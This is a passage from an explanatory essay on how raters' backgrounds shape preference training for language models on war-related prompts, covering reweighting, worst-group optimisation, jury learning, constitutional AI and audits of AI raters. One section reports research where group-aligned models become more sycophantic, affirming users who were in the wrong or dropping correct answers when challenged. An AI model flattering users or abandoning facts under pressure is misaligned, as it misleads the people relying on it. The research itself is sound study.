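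Reweighting reduces precision somewhat. With these weights, 400 raters give an overall figure about as precise as 230 chosen at random would. That loss is acceptable if the designer hired extra veterans in order to compare the groups. Increasing the weight of a group with too few raters is riskier, since multiplying the votes of three veterans to represent a whole population mostly magnifies three people's quirks.

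The weights also correct only for the traits she recorded. If the veterans on a crowdwork site are unusually young, weighting by service won't correct for their age. She still has to choose the target population, and veterans would get very different weights with an Israeli target than with an American one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of merging conflicting preferences involves value choices. That seems right, but choosing a target population at least lets other people see and criticise the choice.

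### Protecting the group that fares worst

Chakraborty and colleagues propose judging a model by how well it serves its least satisfied group. Instead of maximising the average reward, training looks for the model that maximises

(smallest average reward in any group) − (1/β) × (drift from the starting model)

The method needs no record of raters' backgrounds. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. With 60 simulated raters, it had placed every rater in the right group after four rounds. At each step of the final training, the method identifies the group that the current model serves worst and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

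One test compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The model trained to protect the worst-off group won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, with ten raters from the first group for every one from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

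This approach suits cases where one answer can satisfy all the groups. In an experiment with film reviews, one simulated group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a model can easily write a review that is both. On the torture prompt, there may be no single answer that satisfies all the groups.

In ordinary training, only the gap between two rewards matters, but here adding a constant to *one group's* rewards can change which group counts as worst off. In the invented example, the reward gap between A and B is 0.85 for veterans and −0.20 for everyone else. If the designer sets each group's average reward for the two answers to zero, a model that starts out balanced will keep giving each answer half the time. If she instead sets the reward for each group's less preferred answer to zero, the model will give A only 19% of the time with β at 10. Both conventions fit the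 raters' choices equally well, so she needs another reason to choose between them.

The method also protects every cluster equally, regardless of its size or its members' reasons. A cluster could be a handful of careless raters or a handful of people who approve of any strike by their own army. Before using the method, the designer should look at who is in each cluster and what they want.

### Predicting individual raters

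*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer decide, after the ratings have been collected, whose judgements count. The software learns to predict how each rater would judge a new text. It combines a language model's representation of the text with what it has learned about the rater and the groups she belongs to, much as a film site predicts how a subscriber would rate a film. The designer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom three are veterans.

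The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's score, and calculates

verdict = median over juries of (average score within each jury)

Taking the median makes it unlikely that a few badly predicted jurors will decide the outcome. The software also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently, and finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict. In the invented example, a jury with two veterans would lean towards B on average, and one with three would lean towards A. If changing one seat would reverse the verdict, the designer should not treat it as settled.

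Gordon and colleagues trained the software on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied. Their choices changed the verdict on 14% of comments, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

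The approach suits designers who have one large data set and several uses for it. It needs enough veterans in the original pool and enough ratings from each of them. Most of Kumar and colleagues' raters had judged only about 20 comments. With so few ratings per person, the software presumably relies on information about the rater's group, and may predict how a stereotypical veteran would rate a comment instead of how that person would. The software also produces ratings, not text, so a designer would have to use the ratings to label pairs of answers before training a language model on those pairs.

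Juries also give a lot of power to whoever composes them. A designer with firm views on torture could try different juries until one agreed with her. To prevent this, designers should decide on a jury's composition before seeing any verdicts, or at least publish the results for every composition they tried.

### Learning the split itself

Another option is to train a model to predict how raters divide, for instance that 58% would prefer A and 42% B. Developers usually do this by minimising

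loss = −(p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q))

where p is the share of raters who chose A and q is the model's prediction. The loss is smallest when q equals p, so the model has no incentive to round 58% up to certainty.

Such a model is good at finding contested items. A designer could use ordinary training for items where it predicts agreement, and look closely at those where it predicts an even split. But it needs a lot of ratings. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and even 100 raters leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a single item. Training helps by pooling information from similar items, but Dehghan and colleagues decided against using such a model because they had too few raters.

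Gordon and colleagues object that a designer can see from a split vote how many people disagree, but not who or why. Keeping each rater's background with their vote solves most of this problem.

Knowing the split also doesn't settle what the model should say. A model trained to give A 58% of the time and B 42% of the time would match the public's views overall. But a person who asked it about torture once would get one side's opinion, chosen by chance, with no sign that the other exists.

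### Steering a model to a group

A model can express different opinions for different groups. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, added a small module to a language model and trained it on survey answers from several groups to predict a new group's answers from a handful of examples. It matched opinions about 7% better than the best alternative across 22 American groups, and about 8% better across 14 countries. The surveys were multiple-choice, and answering them is very different from writing a paragraph about an air strike. Still, the method might let a user ask how people in each of two warring countries see a strike, without the designer having to choose between their views.

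A model can also appear to adapt to individual users when it has mostly become milder for everyone. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compared seven ways of adjusting a model's answers to each user's sensitivity to toxic language without retraining the model. All seven reduced the error in matching users' preferences, by 28% to 47%. But the method with the largest reduction worked largely by making the text safer in general, and did little to target what each user minded most. Another method, which rewrote users' prompts, made the match worse for mixed-race users. A designer who steers a model towards veterans should therefore check that it fits veterans better than it fits everyone else.

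Steering can have the side effect of changing a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) aligned four models to 13 American demographic groups, using each group's most common answers to survey questions. They then measured sycophancy on questions that gave no hint of the user's background. In one test, the models replied to people's accounts of conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In another, a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

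Training with direct preference optimisation made the models represent every group's opinions better, but sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. Aligning to Democrats made three of the four models more inclined to affirm people who were in the wrong, while aligning to Republicans made all four less inclined to do so. But the models aligned to Democrats gave up fewer correct answers when challenged, so aligning a model to a group can make it more sycophantic in one way and less in another. Averaging the seven measures into a single score hid at least half of the change.

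Some of what looks like flattery may be opinion learned from the raters. A model that has absorbed a group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it is no more likely to flatter the person asking. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this. They also trained each model only once per group and method, so the pattern for any particular group could change on a second run, and they used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

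That study did not align a model to veterans or war survivors. A designer who does so could give the model the hospital prompt before and after training, challenge its correct answer each time, and count how often it backs down. A better match to veterans' opinions would not justify training that makes the model abandon the Geneva Convention when a user objects.

Steering also hides disagreement within a group if it relies on the most common answer. Bereaved Israelis on the left and right differed sharply in their empathy for a Palestinian, so a model aligned to the most common answer among "the bereaved" would reflect the views of whichever camp was larger.

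### Which rule suits which prompt

A majority vote works well for the hospital prompt, provided that the raters know the law. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Raters trained in the same army may share a mistake, in which case adding more of them won't help. When qualified raters disagree, someone should look up the rule. Protecting the worst-off group makes no sense here, because a group's mistake about the law on hospitals has no claim to be represented.

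For the torture prompt, the best starting point is to sample the chosen population, reweight the votes where necessary, and record how each group split. The designer can then see whether the result depends on how many veterans she hired, as it does in the invented example. Reweighting that example's votes to match American adults leaves A with 46.8%, and with β at 10, an initially balanced model would give A only 21% of the time. A vote that close is a poor reason for a model to favor one side so heavily.

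The strike prompt is where pooling does worst, since the result mostly reflects which country supplied more raters. Hiring equal numbers from each side stops one country from outvoting the other, but the votes may simply cancel out. It would help to ask raters which answers they find *acceptable* as well as which they like best. Suppose, in another invented example, that raters in two warring countries judge three answers:

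| Answer | Acceptable in the first country | Acceptable in the second country | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the strike | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Condemns the strike | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Sets out what is known, what is disputed and what the law requires | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

An average would reject the third answer, although it is the only one that a substantial share of people in both countries can accept. A rule that protects the worse-off side would choose it. Percentages also avoid the problem of where to set zero, because 45% means the same thing in both countries. For this purpose, the designer should define the sides by allegiance and not leave the grouping to software, which might sort people by how long they like answers to be.

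### When to present several views

The third answer in that example reports a disagreement without taking a side. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that even methods meant to respect diversity can select a single answer when several would have been acceptable. On contested questions, an answer that presents more than one view may be acceptable to more people than any answer that argues for one.

This makes most sense when raters still disagree after learning the relevant facts, and when the split follows their values or loyalties. The strike prompt usually qualifies, and so does the moral part of the torture prompt. The legal part doesn't, because the Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, so an answer that presented the ban as one opinion among several would be false. A good answer could state the law, then explain why some people think torture could be justified to save lives and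 why others reject it even then.

Whether both sides accept an answer also doesn't determine whether it is true. If an investigation has established that a building held only civilians, the answer should say so, even if most raters in one country find that unacceptable. The designer should settle such facts before collecting votes and remove any answer that gets them wrong. Otherwise, a rule that favours answers both sides can accept will reward answers that leave out facts embarrassing to either side.

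Raters can choose an answer that presents several views only if they are shown one. Two answers sampled from the same model will often take the same position, so the designer may need to write some multi-view answers or prompt a model for them. She should also vary the length of these answers separately from their content, because an answer that covers two views is usually longer, and raters who prefer it may just like longer answers.

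## Written rules and AI raters in place of human votes

If a designer already knows that answers about disputed air strikes should set out both sides' views, she may not need human raters to vote. She can write that preference as a rule and have a language model apply it to every pair of answers. This costs far less than hiring raters in two warring countries. The outcome then depends on who wrote the rule and how the language model interprets it, rather than on how many veterans are in the rater pool.

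### From a rule to a reward

Anthropic published the best-known version of this method in 2022, under the name constitutional AI. It works roughly like this:

1. People write a list of principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer.
2. The model answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
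3. The retrained model generates two answers to each of many prompts. A language model acting as the AI rater reads both, along with a principle, and picks one.
4. The developer trains a reward model on those picks and uses it to train the main model, just as with human choices.

People's backgrounds can still affect the result, because people write the principles and many of the prompts. Anthropic's 2022 work reused attacks written by crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues had recruited, so topics that never occurred to those workers were less likely to come up. The AI rater learned how to judge from human-written text, and often from earlier human preference data. Somebody also has to audit the AI rater's picks, usually by comparing them with people's.

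The people who write the rules also choose the examples that illustrate them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes short sample answers to hard prompts near the boundary between following a rule and breaking it, usually with one answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. An AI rater judging an unfamiliar war will presumably rely on whichever examples seem closest, so it matters which wars the rule writers had in mind.

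An AI rater can also be too consistent. If 55% of human raters choose answer A for the torture prompt, the reward gap is 0.20. An AI rater that picks A 95% of the time creates a gap of 2.94, and a model that began evenly balanced would then give A 95% of the time even with β at 1. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem when their AI rater reasoned step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were so close to 0% or 100% that they restricted them to between 40% and 60%. This limits the reward gap for any pair to about 0.41, the same gap a 60–40 split among human raters would produce.

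### Current rules on war and political violence

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists seven things the models must never do, whatever anyone asks. Several involve mass violence, such as helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties or helping a group to seize illegitimate military control. Torture and ordinary war crimes are not on the list, but that doesn't make them acceptable, because Askell and Carlsmith expect the model's judgement to rule out most bad conduct and keep fixed rules for a few flagrant cases. On political questions, they want the models to give balanced information and use neutral terms by default, and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

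OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) rules out any use of its models to facilitate war crimes, genocide, torture or terrorism, but also tells the models never to avoid a topic just because it is controversial. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, the latest in August 2026. The listed changes mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the models' own limits, and none concerns war.

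The hospital prompt is the easiest of the three. OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a user who insists that any stored rifle ends a hospital's protection should be told the same law as everyone else. But general rules like this one don't state the law, and an AI rater that misunderstands it will reward wrong answers thousands of times. The designer can reduce that risk by putting Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention into the AI rater's instructions, which is much easier than teaching it to hundreds of crowdworkers.

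The user in the torture prompt asks whether torture is permissible, not how to do it, so a ban on helping torturers doesn't settle how the model should answer. OpenAI wants a balanced answer by default, but generally wants the model to argue for one side if the user asks. In one of its examples, the model argues at a user's request that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. A request for the best argument for torturing a prisoner looks similar. However, OpenAI also forbids its models to encourage illicit behaviour, a rule users cannot override, so the AI rater has to decide whether such an argument counts as encouragement.

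Askell and Carlsmith's guidance can support two different answers to the same prompt about torture. They ask for several perspectives where there is no moral consensus, but they also want the model to give its real assessment of hard moral dilemmas, and they treat deliberate vagueness as dishonest. Whether the model should say "never" or lay out the debate therefore depends partly on whether the wrongness of torture counts as settled. Veterans and civilians might disagree about that, as might people in different countries.

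Both companies' rules seem to favour an answer to the strike prompt that sets out what is known, what is disputed and what the law requires. That is a clear improvement on pooling votes. But Askell and Carlsmith want the model to seem fair to people "across the political spectrum", a standard that fits a dispute between political parties better than a war between countries. People in the two countries may not agree on whether "strike", "operation" or "massacre" is the neutral word.

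Balance is also only a default. OpenAI lets businesses that build products on its models assign the model a point of view. In its example, a business has the model oppose affirmative action, and the user may not know this. Anthropic also lets its business customers change the default. A news site in a country at war could presumably have either company's model defend that country's military strikes, within the limits of the company's other rules.

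Askell and Carlsmith want the model to refuse to help with coups, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They also accept that legitimate governments may need to develop dangerous capabilities for defence. To judge legitimacy, they suggest checking whether a government's leaders gained power by a fair process, answer to courts and voters, and act openly. These tests work well for an obvious coup but would help less with Hanson and Knuppe's story of a crowd surrounding a state capitol, because the government that sends in the army might pass all three.

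An older OpenAI rule has a similar gap. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule from the February 2025 version against contributing to "extremist agendas that promote violence". To apply it to a civil war, an AI rater has to decide which armed groups are extremists, which the two sides often disagree about.

### A few authors in place of many raters

The most serious objection to written rules is that they replace the experience of hundreds or thousands of raters with that of a handful of people. Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and three other people made significant contributions. A random sample of five American adults would have a 70% chance of including no veterans. AI company staff are not a random sample, and they share an employer and an industry, which crowdworkers generally don't.

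Both companies consult more widely than this. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The earlier models are a doubtful source of new perspectives because Anthropic trained them on its previous rules. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and any employee can propose a change. Authors can also borrow from documents with broader support. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though it also drew on Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026).

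A stronger reply is that people can read written rules and argue with them. Nobody can look at 100,000 votes and see what the raters believed about torture. Lawfare similarly contrasts Claude's constitution, which seems to invite public review, with the standing instructions that some other laboratories give their models and keep private. OpenAI adds that a public rule lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. If it is deliberate, they can object to the rule. Once the company changes the rule, the AI rater can judge the old pairs again in days, without the company recruiting anyone.

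This reply works only for rules specific enough to disagree with. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Few people would object to it, but it doesn't specify what brotherhood requires towards an enemy, so an AI rater relies on whatever it learned in training. A precise rule such as "call a strike unlawful only if an independent investigation has found it so" makes its writers' values visible, so people could object, for instance, that it favours armies that keep investigators out.

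Askell and Carlsmith defend Anthropic's choice not to make everything precise. They argue that rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its character more broadly. A model that always recommends professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. On contested security questions, it also lets people's backgrounds influence the model again, in a form that outsiders can't inspect, because the model's judgement comes partly from human writing and human ratings.

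OpenAI argues that people still need a text they can debate, however intelligent models become, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. That seems right for the torture prompt. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes about hospitals, but its capability wouldn't determine how much weight to give a prisoner's suffering.

Publishing rules does not guarantee that models will follow them, either. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the text and can have unintended effects. It has released test scenarios to measure the difference. If the rules are "open to correction", it also matters who corrects them. At OpenAI, a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, complains that Anthropic's document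 does not specify who is in charge of changes or has to approve them.

### Asking the public about the rules

Companies have tried to involve the public in writing the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to Claude 3's constitution.

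OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour. OpenAI credits them with some changes to the Model Spec, but its announcement has no breakdown by country. In its release notes, OpenAI also attributes several September 2025 edits partly to public input, without identifying which ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much influence the participants had, and impossible to tell whether they included people from countries at war.

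Exercises like these are better at finding agreement than at settling disputes. The American project kept proposals with support across the main groups of opinion, which leaves out the questions that divide people. Most rules about war would probably fail that test unless they were vague.

Still, it makes sense to ask people in two warring countries about rules instead of answers, because loyalty is less likely to sway their judgment. They know which army an answer to the strike prompt helps, whereas the rule about independent investigations will apply to both armies. Loyalty will still have some effect, since people can often guess which side a rule will favour. If investigators have mostly criticised one army, its supporters will probably want a different rule. But a designer could put ten candidate rules to a few hundred people in each country and keep those that most people in each country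 accept.

### Simulating the missing raters

A designer who can't find enough veterans might tell an AI rater to answer as a veteran would. Researchers have tried this with demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues had a small language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, score the images in DIVE. They measured how similarly the model and each group of human raters ranked the images, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

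When the prompt didn't mention demographics, the average correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.024. Describing the demographic group raised it to about 0.23, and adding sample ratings didn't raise it further. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.23 means that when people rated one of two images as more harmful, the model agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

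The correlation rose by 0.19 to 0.23 for every broad group, even though the groups' own ratings differed only slightly, so the model's knowledge of each group is probably not the main reason for the improvement. Telling the model to take any person's viewpoint may have made it do the whole task better. A designer can check for this by describing the *wrong* group. If a model told to answer as a young man predicts older women's ratings equally well, it isn't simulating either group.

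Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a larger test with 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models judged how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared their predictions with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. They compared the whole spread of ratings instead of the averages. In one example, four men all gave a comment middling scores, while two of four women found it not offensive at all and one found it extremely offensive. The averages were identical. The researchers' measure is

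similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move to match) / 4

In this example, ratings would have to move one step on average, so the similarity between the men and the women is 0.75.

When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. They matched men and women about equally well. An AI rater without a persona is therefore not neutral, and may already rate like some of the people a designer finds easiest to hire.

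Naming a group helped 10 of the 11 "base" models, which had learned only to predict text. It helped five and hurt five of the 12 models that developers had further trained to follow instructions, the kind a designer would normally use. On average, it brought these 12 models closer to White raters and to men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The effect was worst on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074.

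The models seem to have followed stereotypes. This table shows how far each group's real offensiveness ratings were from the overall average, and how far naming the group shifted the ratings of the instruction-trained models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference | Shift in AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
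| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and also produced a difference for women that did not exist in the human ratings. Larger models matched people better overall, but naming a group helped them no more than it helped smaller models. The evidence is limited because all the texts were in English, each had only about six ratings, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

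Neither study simulated veterans or war survivors, but there are reasons to expect simulations of them to be at least as inaccurate. Popular images of veterans are often wrong. The Ukrainian public, for example, expects psychological instability in veterans far more than veterans themselves do, and a model trained on the public's writing could easily learn that belief. Veterans also hold opposing views, which a single persona would blur together. If a simulation exaggerated the six-point American gap on defensive force by half, as the models did for Black raters, it would produce a nine-point gap. A designer might then mistake the model's stereotype for an effect of military service.

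She could test a simulation by collecting ratings from real veterans and checking whether the model predicts them better with the description "veteran" than with no description or an irrelevant one, such as "retired teacher". She would still have to recruit some veterans for this test. If the simulation passes, it might extend their ratings to new prompts of the same kind. But she should not count its ratings as additional people when she calculates a margin of error, because a thousand simulated veterans from one model share all of that model's mistakes.

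### Auditing an AI rater

Swapping the armies' names in an account of a strike tests whether a rater is loyal to one side. This test is easier to run on AI raters than on people, because an AI rater that judges each version in a separate session has no memory of the other. The designer can run hundreds of strikes both ways and count how often the verdict changes with the name. She should use the names of real armies, since a model won't have read about invented ones. She should also swap the order of the two answers being compared, because AI raters sometimes favour whichever comes first.

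An AI rater that passes could still be wrong about both armies in the same way, for example by excusing too many civilian deaths. Only people can judge that, and their backgrounds matter as much here as in ordinary rating. The designer should have people from each side, and some with no tie to either, judge the same sample of pairs without seeing the AI rater's picks.

If each side gives one majority verdict on each of 400 pairs, the margin of error on its rate of agreement with the AI rater is about five percentage points. If the AI rater agreed with one side on 75% of pairs and with the other on 55%, the designer would have good evidence that the rules, or the way the rater applied them, favoured the first side. She could then look at the pairs that produced the difference and rewrite the rule that applied to them. Such an audit needs far fewer human judgements than a full set of preference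 data, so she can spend more on finding the right people.
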